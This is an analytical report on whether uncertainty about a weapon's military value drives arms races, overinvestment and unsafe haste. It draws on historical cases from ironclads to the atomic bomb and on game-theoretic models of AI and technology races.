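# Arms races in technologies of uncertain military value, from interwar bombers to AI

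## What is a technology of uncertain military value?

A technology of uncertain military value is one that governments build, or try to build, without good grounds for knowing what it would do in a war. Its military value is how much it changes who wins, or who gives way in a crisis, once rivals have responded to it. The long-range bomber and poison gas were such technologies between the world wars, and artificial intelligence (AI) is one now. The intercontinental missiles of the late 1950s also belong in this group, but for a slightly different reason. American officials had a fair idea of what the missiles could do but a very poor idea of how many the Soviet Union had.

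People often suspect that this kind of ignorance drives arms races. A government that cannot rule out that a new weapon will decide the next war pays for it as a precaution, its rival does the same, and both may rush it into service before it is fully tested. The opposite view, which gets less attention, is that governments mostly wait when they are unsure of a weapon. Choosing between these views requires precise definitions of "arms race", "uncertainty" and "waste", because each term covers several different things.

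### Racing in numbers and racing in novelty

An arms race is a contest in which rivals build up weapons faster because of each other. Armed forces also grow because a shipyard needs orders or a minister wants jobs, but Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, excluded such growth. The United States Navy expanded in the 1880s and 1890s, apparently not in response to any rival, so it was not in an arms race. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, criticizes the phrase "arms race" as a crude metaphor that leads policymakers to see an endless loop of action and reaction and to misjudge the threats they face. This is a good reason to ask for evidence of the loop in each case, but it does not show that loops never occur.

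Some scholars prefer a test based on military spending. Michael Wallace proposed in 1979 that two rivals are in an arms race when their rivalry makes military spending grow abnormally fast, by more than 10 per cent a year rather than the usual 4 or 5. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applied this test to military AI and concluded that the competition was real and risky but was not an arms race.

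A spending test suits some races better than others. Huntington distinguished quantitative races, where each side adds more of a weapon both already understand, from qualitative races, where each side tries to master a new one. Governments mainly decide how much to add in the first kind and how soon to act in the second. France and Germany raced in quantity before 1914. The French army reorganised in 1889 and drafted more young men, and the Germans added 20,000 men the next year. France began a qualitative race in 1858 when it laid down four ironclad warships while the British Admiralty was still ordering wooden ones. By May 1861 France had fifteen ironclads built or under construction and Britain had seven, but five years later Britain had regained the lead, by nineteen to thirteen. Huntington likened a quantitative race to a marathon and a qualitative one to a series of hundred-yard dashes,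 each from a fresh starting line. Koubi (1999), in *Military Technology Races*, observes that rivalry between superpowers often takes the qualitative form.

Huntington also noticed that races over new technology seldom raise military budgets, because the new weapons displace old ones. British naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867, while ironclads were replacing wooden battleships. It fell again, from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, when Britain introduced the Dreadnought, the battleship that made every earlier one obsolete. By Wallace's test, Britain was hardly racing in those years. Any waste in such a race is therefore more likely to be found in what a government stopped buying than in its total spending.

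### Three unknowns

A government can be ignorant about a new weapon in three ways, and it can suffer from any one of them without the others.

A technology is technically uncertain when no one knows whether it can be made to work. The US Navy spent fifteen years and about $500 million on a rail gun, which fires projectiles with electromagnetic force instead of explosives. Test shots reached hypersonic speeds, but the barrels wore out fast, the gun fired slowly and ships could not supply enough power. The Navy cancelled the programme in 2021 (Lin 2026, *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*).

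Value uncertainty is uncertainty about what a technology would do in war, which can remain even if both sides fully understand the technology. A device can work as its engineers promised and still disappoint in war. Germany's V-2 missile and Me-262 jet fighter had capabilities well beyond those of ordinary weapons in the Second World War, yet Lin argues that they reduced Germany's fighting power overall because they came late and drained resources from conventional arms. Similarly, Robert Gates, as US defence secretary, objected to the plan for using an airborne laser to shoot down missiles, which would have kept a fleet of 747s circling inside enemy airspace.

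Military value is hard to estimate mostly because enemies adapt. The physicist Herbert York coined the phrase "fallacy of the last move" for the belief that one new weapon will settle a competition for good. In 1971 Melvin Laird, then US defence secretary, called missiles with several independently aimed warheads the last frontier of American advantage in strategic nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union soon had its own, which were bigger and could carry more warheads each, and both sides then had an incentive to strike first in a crisis. People also underestimate military value. In 1977 government auditors criticised GPS because its intended users had not formally established a need for it, yet American commanders now worry that they depend on it too much.

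Rival uncertainty is not knowing what the other side has built or how close it is. In Huntington's example from 1914, the Germans estimated that the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French estimated that the German army had 134,000 more than theirs. The two agreed about the forces of third countries, so they knew how to count soldiers but miscounted those of the rival they feared.

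These unknowns call for different remedies. If a government's main worry would disappear once it had a complete and accurate inventory of its rival's weapons, the problem is rival uncertainty. A government can learn from spies or satellite photographs how many missiles its rival has, but not how months of bombing would affect a city's willingness to go on fighting, because the rival does not know that either.

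By that test, the main unknown with bombers and gas was their value. In the missile gap, the false belief around 1960 that the Soviet Union led in long-range missiles, the main unknown was what the rival had. AI has all three unknowns at once. Engineers do not yet know how reliable they can make it in combat. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Michael Horowitz, a scholar of military innovation and by his own account extremely bullish on AI for defence, still sees "a lot of uncertainty" about how it will shape power in future wars. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* cites the AI expert Missy Cummings's point that a rival's progress in software is hard to check and fairly easy to fake. Scharre also compares AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology with uses everywhere, so the question of its military value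 is really many separate questions.

### Why peacetime evidence is weak

*Learning from Contemporary Conflicts to Prepare for Future War*, an essay at the History News Network, calls war "the final auditor of military institutions". Wars between major powers are rare, however, so governments have to rely on trials. Officials choose the target and the day, and the target does not usually try to defeat the attack. Lin describes an American recognition system trained to guard a perimeter by learning how people walk. A squad of marines got past it by hiding under cardboard boxes, holding a small tree in front of themselves and somersaulting for more than 1,000 feet. An enemy would be at least as inventive as the marines and have more reason to get past it.

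People who report on trials often have a stake in the result. A programme manager competes with others for money, and reporting defects candidly may end the programme before it can show results. Lin points out that outsiders cannot tell whether such a manager is distorting the truth or sincerely believes the good news, and that the effect on the institution may be the same.

Experience in war resolves only some of the uncertainty, because the next enemy may fight differently. According to *The Past as Future* (Terriff, 2014), the US Army in the 1990s pictured future war as a repeat of its 1991 victory over Iraq with better information technology. When American columns drove towards Baghdad in March 2003, irregular fighters attacked them from armed trucks. Lieutenant General William Wallace, commanding the Army's V Corps, said the enemy was "a bit different than the one we war-gamed against".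 Terriff cites the historian Michael Howard's observation, made decades earlier, that all armed services find it difficult to foresee war correctly in peacetime.

Poor evidence can still inform a forecast. *Joint Concept Development Experimentation* (2011), by the Washington think tank CSBA, argues that good field exercises have helped armed forces anticipate major changes over the past century. Terriff's case partly supports this. Many writers in the 1990s predicted irregular fighting, and the Marine Corps was developing tactics for it in crowded cities. The right forecast was available, and Terriff attributes the Army's neglect of it to a culture centred on large conventional battles. We can therefore sometimes tell whether officials could have known better.

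### Bad outcomes and bad decisions

The answer to that question determines what counts as overinvestment, which means spending more on a technology than was justified by what people could have known at the time. A programme can fail without having been an overinvestment. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion, has a one in five chance of working, and would be worth $10 billion to the state if it did. Its expected value is $2 billion, so a sensible government would fund it despite the 80% chance of failure.

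Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous*, draws a similar distinction for whole build-ups. A state is right to arm when its situation requires it, even if war follows. Glaser calls arming "suboptimal" when it poorly matches the state's security environment, in which case the build-up and any race it sets off leave the state less secure. Because that environment includes rivals, a cheap weapon can be a bad investment if it provokes an expensive response.

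The American atomic bomb programme is the clearest example of how far the belief behind a decision can be from the facts. Scientists pressed for the programme because they feared a German bomb. In June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort, so there was no race with Germany to win. In 1944 the project still took 0.4 per cent of US gross domestic product. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article mostly warns against needless sprints, but it judges the scientists "surely right" in 1942, given how little they knew. That seems correct, but it leaves open whether the same effort would have remained justified as intelligence improved.

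Hindsight can make a decision look better than it was, as well as worse. Huntington defends the decisions to build the Dreadnought and the American hydrogen bomb partly by arguing that rivals' later actions proved them wise. This is weak evidence, since a rival that builds second may have been planning to build anyway or may simply be responding. His better argument for the Dreadnought rests on what the Admiralty could see at the time. Several navies had been considering such ships since 1903, and the United States authorised two in March 1905.

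"Could have known" has to include what officials could have found out with reasonable effort. Otherwise, a government could claim ignorance just by not commissioning tests that might give unwelcome results.

### Haste, and testing with a rival

Reckless deployment means fielding a system before it has had the testing its risks call for, in order not to fall behind. An accident alone does not prove that a deployment was reckless, because armed forces tolerate a good deal of danger even in ordinary times. Scharre reports that accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020.

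Scharre's example of a rushed weapon is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. The programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a hazardous airflow condition called a vortex ring state, and in April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager blamed the haste on a funding deadline. Attributing a rushed weapon to an arms race therefore requires ruling out domestic causes like this one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, isolate the international cause in a mathematical model where states give up some of a technology's safety to perform better in the race.

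One proposed remedy is shared evaluation, in which rivals test a technology together, or test it by agreed methods and exchange the results. This is more modest than a treaty limiting weapons because nobody has to promise to build less. Joint trials could show whether a device works. They might even show something about its military value if one side made a serious effort to attack and the other to defend.

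A joint trial would not necessarily slow the race. If the weapon performed very well, both governments would have a reason to buy it. Huntington also considered information about the other side's forces a precondition for an arms race, since governments cannot match what they know nothing about. Agreement would be hard to reach in any case. Almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that this creates a dilemma for states trying to cooperate over arms.

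### The claim and its rival

This report tests the claim that uncertainty about a technology's military value causes overinvestment and reckless deployment. Advocates of the claim can also cite AI Prospects' *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, which says that rivals interpret the same uncertainty differently, so one government's reasonable hedge looks like aggression to another. If the claim is right, we would expect governments to spend most freely when they understand a technology least, and to cut back as disappointing evidence accumulates.

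The rival claim is that uncertainty makes states cautious, in which case spending should follow a demonstration that the technology works. Drones fit this reasonably well. *How to become a first mover*, a study of how states developed drones, links their spread to the effectiveness they had arguably already shown. The nineteenth-century Royal Navy had a rule never to introduce an invention that would make existing ships obsolete, but to be ready to outbuild any country that did. It depended on shipyards that could recover a lost lead within a few years. The rule is imperfect evidence that uncertainty causes caution, because Britain also had an interest in not devaluing the largest fleet in the world. France, which had a smaller fleet and no hope of winning on numbers, built ironclads first.

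## Why would a state build a weapon before knowing whether it works?

A government can expect a weapon to fail and still have good reason to build it, because facing an enemy who has the weapon could be far worse than paying for a programme that fails. This is the simplest explanation of why a state would build a weapon before knowing whether it works.

### Unequal losses

Suppose two rival states must each decide whether to build a new weapon, without knowing what the other will choose. Building costs 10, in whatever unit they use to weigh money against security. With probability p the technology is decisive, and otherwise it is useless. A state loses 200 if only its rival has a decisive weapon, and gains 200 if it alone has one. If both have it, neither gains anything on the other. With p at 10%, the average results for one of the states are:

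| | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State abstains** | 0 | −20 |
| **State builds** | +10 | −10 |

The −20 is a 10% chance of losing 200, and the +10 is a 10% chance of gaining 200, minus the 10 it costs to build. Whatever the rival does, the state does better by building. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both build. Each spends 10 and gains no advantage over the other, which leaves both worse off than if neither had built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

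Building is the better choice here whenever 200p exceeds 10, so whenever p, the probability that the weapon works, is above 5%. Two governments that are each 90% sure a weapon is useless will therefore both build it. Across ten such technologies, each government would spend 100 and get, on average, one decisive weapon, which the other would also have.

Each state made a reasonable bet given what it knew, so neither overinvested individually. Together they still wasted resources, and neither could have avoided this by being less fearful. Uncertainty is not the reason they race. If both were sure that the weapon was decisive, they would build it with even less hesitation, since they would lose 200 by abstaining instead of 20. But uncertainty leads them to build the other nine technologies as well, so a test that both sides believed could change what they buy.

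Trust starts to matter when a state would gain less from having the weapon alone than it would lose if only its rival had it. Suppose sole possession gains a state only 50, and the chance that the weapon works, p, is 10%. Building against a rival that abstains then brings in 5 on average and costs 10, so a state that trusts its rival to abstain will abstain too. A state that expects its rival to build will still build, because spending 10 is better than losing 20 on average. If the rival has a one-in-three chance of building, the average loss is 6.7 whether the state builds or abstains. Trust only affects the decision when p is between 5% and 20%. Above 20%, the average gain from sole possession exceeds the cost of building, so a state will build even if it trusts its rival to abstain.

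A loss of 200 and a gain of 50 would fit a state that mainly wants to keep what it has. The gain could also be smaller if the state fears how the loser would react. AI Prospects argues that a state that believed it was losing an AI race might take extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones. It also argues that rivals should lean towards cooperation because none can be confident of winning, but this argument is weaker, since in the example a state builds at any chance above 5%.

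The problem with explaining arms races by unequal losses is that the same reasoning can justify almost any weapon. It multiplies a small probability by a large loss, and nobody can measure either. If the loss is 2,000 instead of 200, a 0.5% chance is enough to justify spending 10, and a government would have to build nearly everything its engineers propose. Governments turn most proposals down, partly because they could spend the 10 on weapons they already know to work. States that cannot afford enough proven weapons may be the most tempted to build unproven ones. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* cites Kuo's argument that innovation is riskiest when a state's commitments outgrow its resources, because new technology then seems to offer a cheap way to close the gap.

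### The value of waiting

In the example each state decides once, but a real government can usually study a weapon before committing to it. The option value of waiting is the benefit of delaying a costly decision until the government knows more. Economists compare this choice to a financial option, which gives its holder the right but not the obligation to buy something later, and they call the study of such choices real-options theory.

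Suppose that a state's rival will never build the weapon, and that in a year everyone will know whether it is decisive. If the state builds today, it gains 10 on average. If it waits, it builds only if the weapon turns out to be decisive, which has a one in ten chance. It then gains 190, so the average gain from waiting is 19. Waiting is nearly twice as good, provided the delay itself does little harm.

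Now suppose the rival builds today. A state that waits has a 90% chance of avoiding paying for a useless weapon, and a 10% chance of spending a year exposed to a decisive weapon that it cannot match. If that year does 50 in harm, the average loss from waiting is 6 (a 10% chance of losing 50 and then paying 10), compared with 10 for building at once. If the year does 150 in harm, the average loss from waiting is 16, and the state should build now. The two choices are equal when the harm is 90. A rival's head start therefore removes the advantage of waiting only if a year's lead does nearly half as much harm as a permanent one.

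The same fear drives investment in models of competing firms. A firm with no competitor should invest only when it expects a large profit, because investing means giving up the chance to learn more. *Option Exercise Games* (Grenadier 2002) found that competition drastically reduces the value of waiting, so firms invest when they expect to do barely better than break even. This explains why rivals build early, but not why they would build at an expected loss, which Grenadier's firms do not do.

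Competition can also make rivals wait longer. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002) models two firms competing for a single patent when both the success of the research and the patent's value are uncertain. Under some conditions one firm invests early and the other follows, but under others both wait longer than a firm with no competitor would, because each fears that its own investment will start a race. The nineteenth-century Royal Navy's rule against introducing inventions that would make its ships obsolete followed a similar logic.

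Delay is also likely when latecomers can learn from whoever goes first. *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2022) models two firms that each hope the other will enter a market first, because the second pays less to enter. Each firm enters at a random time, at a rate equal to the yearly net income it could earn by entering now divided by the amount it would save by going second. If entering would earn 2 a year and going second would save 10, the rate is 0.2 a year. Doubling the saving halves the rate, and both firms wait longer than is good for them jointly.

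States that copy a rival's weapon can also save a great deal. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article argues that the Soviet Union could not have built its atomic bomb so quickly without stealing American secrets. Unlike a company, however, a state may lose a war before it finishes copying. Whether uncertainty hastens or delays a weapon therefore depends on how fast a latecomer can catch up and how much harm the leader can do in the meantime. Officials can often estimate both, even when they cannot say what the weapon would do in a long war.

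Vally Koubi (1998) found in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements* that states tend to put the most into developing a weapon when they are level with each other. The leader outspends the laggard, and both try harder when the laggard catches up. This suggests that fear of falling behind is not the whole explanation, because we would expect it to make the laggard spend more. A state that wrongly thinks its rival has drawn level would also spend as if the race were close.

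Koubi's 1999 article reports that major powers spent on average less than 1 per cent of their military budgets on research and development before the Second World War, and that the share had since risen to 11–13 per cent. Between 1981 and 1987 the US defence budget grew by 38 per cent in real terms, while spending on military research doubled from about $21 billion to $42 billion. In those years the United States began the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the country from Soviet missiles.

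These figures are hard to interpret because a state may fund research either to race for a new weapon or to keep its options open without buying one. The Strategic Defense Initiative cost tens of billions of dollars and, according to Lin, produced no defensive weapon that entered service. We could call that waste, or a very expensive way to find out whether such weapons would work. Waiting at least allows time for testing. In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state in a hurry may give up safety for speed.

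### Arming against an unseen rival

When weapons programs are secret, a government has to guess whether its rival is building. In the version of the example where sole possession gains 50, a state should build once it thinks the chance that its rival is building is above one in three. A cautious government that cannot see into its rival's laboratories will easily put the chance higher, and one that plans for the worst case will act as though the rival is certainly building.

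The Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, began out of fear of a German bomb, a fear shared by scientists including Albert Einstein, Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hitler decided in 1942 not to race for a bomb because his armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the German physicists thought it would take three to four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the raw materials and workers for other weapons.

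Einstein and Szilard later called their part in starting the American atomic bomb project the greatest mistake of their lives. Their regret is poor evidence that they judged badly at the time, because by then they knew that the United States had built a bomb and Germany had not. When they urged the government to act, they had almost no information about Germany's progress and faced an enormous loss if Germany built a bomb first, and few governments would have abstained in that position.

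The Manhattan Project is less useful for explaining why a programme continues, because fear of a German bomb could not have been the motive after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States still dropped two atomic bombs on Japan that August, so a project that began as a race had acquired other purposes. It is also an odd example of overinvestment, since the weapon worked and changed world politics. Any waste came from the hurry. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article argues that better intelligence could have freed resources for other war production and delayed the arrival of nuclear weapons. If so, the United States gathered too little intelligence and used more resources than it needed to because it planned for the worst case.

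Political scientists disagree about whether secrecy generally leads to more arming. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models states that can change the balance of power by investing in arms. If a rival can see the investment perfectly, its threat to attack before the weapon is ready deters the investment. If the investment may go undetected, a state is tempted to arm in secret and reveal the weapon once it is finished. Its rival knows this and may attack even without conclusive evidence. Secrecy therefore makes both arming and war more likely in this model.

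*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It models a big power deciding whether to attack a small one that may have acquired advanced weapons. Some leaders of the big power would never attack, some always would, and opportunists would attack if they knew the small power was unarmed. Inspections that reveal everything therefore give the small power a strong reason to arm. If nobody can see what it has, some opportunists hold back in case it is armed, so it gets some protection without paying for weapons. Saddam Hussein seems to have counted on this "deterrence by doubt" when he refused to make it clear that Iraq no longer had weapons of mass destruction, but the United States invaded in 2003.

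The two models differ mainly in whom the stronger state wants to attack. In Debs and Monteiro's model, it attacks to stop a rival from arming, so openness makes arming dangerous. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, it is an opportunist that attacks a rival with no weapons, so an unarmed rival is safer if it can hide that fact. Both situations occur, and a government that demands inspections needs to know which one it is in.

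Baliga and Sjöström's result also depends on the ratio of the programme's cost to its expected value, which is the chance of success multiplied by the weapon's value in a war. When that ratio is high, the small power will not arm even if inspectors expose it, so secrecy does not help the big power. When the ratio is very low, the small power will probably arm in either case. Secrecy reduces arming enough to suit every kind of big-power leader only when the ratio is between these extremes. For a programme that costs 10 and has an even chance of producing a weapon worth 40, the ratio is 0.5. If the chance of success falls to one in four, the ratio doubles to 1. In this model, doubt about whether a weapon will work therefore discourages building it, which is evidence for the view that uncertainty makes states cautious.

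Uncertainty can also discourage states from going to war. Many models of war assume that states can foresee how the balance of power will change. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead has states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, and finds that war is less likely than the older models predict, although it remains possible. The result is about war rather than buying weapons, but the worst-case planner makes a similar error by treating a possible shift in power as certain.

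### Advocates

How a government judges a weapon matters to programme managers, but also to the laboratory that wants its grant renewed, the firm that wants the contract and the air force that wants the aircraft. In the example, an advocate only has to raise a minister's estimate of p from 3% to 10%, and nobody can prove either figure wrong before a war.

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The government, as the principal, pays an agent who knows more than it does and wants something different. Smith's *Defence Acquisition and Procurement* describes governments made up of "warring tribes" dealing with arms firms that have considerable market and political power. Many countries have tried to reform how they buy weapons, but Smith finds these reforms rarely solve the problem, because the task is hard and the people involved keep the same incentives.

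Advocates can be confident in a weapon's engineering without having established its military value, as American missile defence shows. In 1961 the US Army's director of research testified that no competent technical person he knew questioned any part of Nike Zeus, a system of nuclear-armed interceptors. Five years later the Secretary of the Army said that engineers had solved all the major problems of its successor. The United States opened one missile defence site in 1975 and closed it within months. Lin attributes the closure to the site's cost and to doubts about how it would cope with a large attack.

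Not all such optimism is calculated. US defence secretary Caspar Weinberger argued that missile defence was so desirable that "we can and will find solutions" to any problems. The Army's Future Combat Systems programme, a network of lighter vehicles, drones and sensors, cost at least $19 billion before it was abandoned. A study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that the programme's managers felt they had to stay positive to keep people motivated. Lin links this attitude to a military culture that prizes persistence and to the Second World War, after which Americans widely credited radar and the atomic bomb with victory. Scholars still debate how much either contributed.

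It is hard to say how much overinvestment comes from advocates. Lin's examples are American and mostly concern weapons that their backers called revolutionary, so they don't show how often optimistic forecasts fail in general. Officials who know that programme managers exaggerate can discount their claims and listen to competing services, which have reason to point out the flaws in each other's projects. Some optimism is also useful, as Lin acknowledges, because nobody would develop a weapon that everyone expected to fail.

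Advocates can push for a weapon even when their country has no foreign rival, but a rival makes their job easier because they can blame a defeat on the official who refused to fund the weapon.

### States also neglect new weapons

The same interests can work against a new technology. Older weapons have their own contractors, officers and training schools, which have usually had longer to build support in government. Lin cites a model by Adam Yang in which an armed service accepts an innovation when it fits the service's beliefs about how to fight. On this view, the bias favours familiar ways of fighting, and it helps a new technology only when that technology promises to improve them. The US Army's neglect of irregular warfare in the 1990s fits this pattern.

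Lin concludes that people are too optimistic about technology in the short run and too pessimistic in the long run, a rule of thumb named after the futurist Roy Amara. At the start of the 1991 Gulf War, a portable GPS receiver weighed eight kilograms and was difficult to use. A sceptic who tried one could reasonably have dismissed it, but nearly every vehicle, ship and aircraft the US military operates now has GPS. Early forecasters also tend to look for the obvious use. Kathleen Hicks, a former US deputy defence secretary, has pointed out that electricity mattered in war because it made radios, radar and satellites possible, not because it was used to electrocute enemy troops.

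A government that overpays for a laser and ignores satellite navigation has made two mistakes, even if its total budget looks sensible. But the risk of neglecting a decisive weapon makes a long list of failed programmes less damning. In the original example, building a useless weapon wastes 10, while failing to build a decisive one that the rival has leaves a state 190 worse off than building it would have, so one such omission does as much harm as nineteen useless programmes. If the stakes were that unequal, a government whose new weapons failed nineteen times in twenty would break even, and one with a much better record might be building too little.

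## Does uncertainty lead states to cut corners on safety?

In formal models of technology races, the effect of uncertainty on safety depends on what the states are unsure of. Doubt about who will win generally makes them more careful, while doubt about how far ahead a rival is can make them more or less careful. With bombers and gas, the main unknown was whether the winner would gain anything. The best-known models leave out this doubt, and adding it changes their results a good deal.

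### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, two states compete to be the first to use a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state has a capability, x, which represents its resources and stays fixed during the race. Each chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a state down, so its performance is x − s. A state with a capability of 1.2 that takes every precaution (s = 1) performs at 0.2, behind a state with a capability of 0.8 that takes none.

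The better performer is likelier to win, but luck also counts. If the two performances are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The decisiveness of the race, m, is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20.

The winner uses the technology, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves both states with a payoff of 0. A safe success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to the loser, where η is enmity, or how much worse losing is than winning. At η = 0.9, a rival's safe victory is worth only 0.1 to the loser, barely better than a disaster. Enmity depends on the technology as well as the rivalry. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect little corner-cutting over a next-generation fighter jet, even between bitter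 rivals, because losing that race would do them little harm.

In this model, a state that cuts safety raises its chance of winning but makes victory worth less. The trade is tempting when decisiveness is high, meaning that effort strongly affects who wins. When decisiveness is close to zero, the result is nearly a coin toss, so cutting safety gains almost nothing and both states choose full safety. States are therefore more careful when they cannot tell whether extra effort will bring them closer to a working technology.

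Emery-Xu and colleagues see this pattern in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast how long the work would take. Spending rose steeply, and in 1945 the United States tested a bomb even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared one might ignite the atmosphere.

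The case is suggestive, but either rising decisiveness or rising enmity could explain the hurry, since the United States entered the war in December 1941. The physicists also checked Teller's fear before the test and found such a fire improbable, although they kept worrying about it. Their conduct is weaker evidence of recklessness than if they had skipped the calculation.

### What the rivals know about each other

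The effect of knowing a rival's capability is easiest to see when m is infinite, so that the better performer always wins. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model in this form for teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues later added luck.

When both states know both capabilities, the leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the laggard to overtake. If the leader's advantage is Δ and its safety level is s, the laggard must choose a safety level at least Δ below s to overtake. The laggard gets about s − Δ by overtaking this way and (1 − η)s by letting the leader win. These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/η, so the leader chooses that level, or 1 if Δ/η is more than 1.

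With η at 0.9, a lead of 0.45 gives a safety level of 0.5. The laggard could win only by cutting its own safety to 0.05, and winning that way would be worth no more to it than letting the leader try. Enemies who know they are closely matched take much greater risks. A lead of 0.09 gives a safety level of only 0.1, and the race ends in disaster nine times in ten.

If each state knows only its own capability, weaker states take greater risks. With two states, each chooses a safety level of x/(1 + η), up to a maximum of 1, where x is its capability. At η = 0.9, a state with a capability of 0.38 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and one with a capability of 1.33 chooses 0.7. Because the stronger state wins, the winner's safety level is very low only when both states are weak.

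If neither state knows even its own capability, each has an equal chance of winning and both choose the same safety level. Cutting corners might let a state win a race it would otherwise lose, but it might also spoil a victory the state would have had anyway.

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the chance of disaster with two competitors in each case. In the table, μ is the top of the range from which the model draws each competitor's capability. The higher μ is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking.

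| | Neither capability known | Each knows its own | Both capabilities known to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **μ = 1.44, η = 0.9** | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| **μ = 3, η = 0.9** | 0% | 13% | 27% |
| **μ = 0.5, η = 0.5** | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the middle row, the chance of disaster doubles when the rivals learn each other's capabilities. This is an information hazard, a harm caused by true information becoming known. In the bottom row, where enmity is lower and skill matters less, the same knowledge makes the race somewhat safer.

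Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that ignorance of all capabilities, including one's own, is never riskier than private knowledge, where each state knows only its own, however decisive the race. Whether public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge does depend on decisiveness. With μ at 1.44 and η at 0.9, public knowledge is riskier only when m is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer because a state that can see it is far behind stops cutting corners, while one that knows only its own weakness may cut them in the hope that its rival is weak too. The top row also suggests that public knowledge adds little risk in the extreme case, since private and public knowledge are equally risky when luck plays no part.

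Governments should not try to stay ignorant. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to ignorant of their own capabilities, because they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. That ignorance ends as the research succeeds, and no government can choose to return to it. The number of competitors may be easier to influence. With μ at 1.44, η at 0.9 and nobody's capability known, five competitors face a 68% chance of disaster instead of 20%.

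Secrecy also looks worse when rivals can respond to each other over time. States in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model make a single choice, so they cannot reward a rival for holding back or punish it for racing ahead. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that continually choose how fast to develop a technology. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. When that risk is high enough, each firm can hold back as long as the other does. But if a firm can hide its progress for a time, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think their results might apply to the United States and China.

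### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four cases, which they classify by how far the laggard was behind a capable leader and by what the rivals knew. The table gives the level of risk they think the laggard took.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Each side knows its own capability** | Low: South Africa's nuclear programme | High: the missile race of the 1950s |
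| **Both capabilities are public** | High: the space race | Low: the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The space race fits the model best. President Eisenhower gave the speed of the American satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. That visible success changed American behaviour within weeks. The United States hurried to launch its own satellite, failing in December and succeeding in January. The fit is imperfect because a failed satellite launch is not a disaster for both sides.

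The other cases fit less well. South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, without setting off a race. But it kept the program secret mainly to avoid punishment by the superpowers, which were far ahead of it and were not its competitors. Countries such as Argentina and Brazil may have stayed out of a nuclear race because they could see that they would lose, as the model implies, but they also had to consider the treaty's offer of civilian technology and the threat of retaliation. In the missile race, the United States wrongly believed that it was far behind, but the evidence from Emery-Xu and colleagues mostly concerns how many missiles it built, not whether it skipped precautions.

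With one case for each combination, all chosen to illustrate the model, the table cannot tell us how often races follow it.

### If the prize might be empty

In all these models, the winner always gains something if it avoids disaster. It may come first through luck, but it never discovers that the weapon is useless. The models therefore cover technical uncertainty and rival uncertainty, but not value uncertainty.

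A small change to the model illustrates the possible effect of uncertainty about military value. Suppose the technology has military value only with probability q. If it has none, a safe outcome gives both states a payoff of 1, whoever finished first. The expected payoff from losing to a rival that avoids disaster is then q(1 − η) + (1 − q) = 1 − qη, so the uncertainty in effect lowers enmity from η to qη.

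At q = 0.2, an enmity of 0.9 becomes 0.18. When m is infinite and both capabilities are public, a lead of 0.09 then gives a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.1, and a lead of 0.18 is enough for full safety. States that doubt the value of the prize take fewer risks to get it. On this reasoning, states cut corners on safety because they overestimate q, not because they are uncertain about it.

With μ at 1.44, the chance of disaster is 12% if both states correctly put q at 20%. It rises to 28% if both think q is 50%, and to 49% if both are sure the technology will be decisive. So an advocate who exaggerates a weapon's value can make a race more dangerous as well as more expensive. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly warn that unfounded hype about rapid progress could lead states to take needless risks. Their example was excitement about language models, which looks less like hype now than it did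 in 2023. A government that discounts every such claim will therefore also make mistakes.

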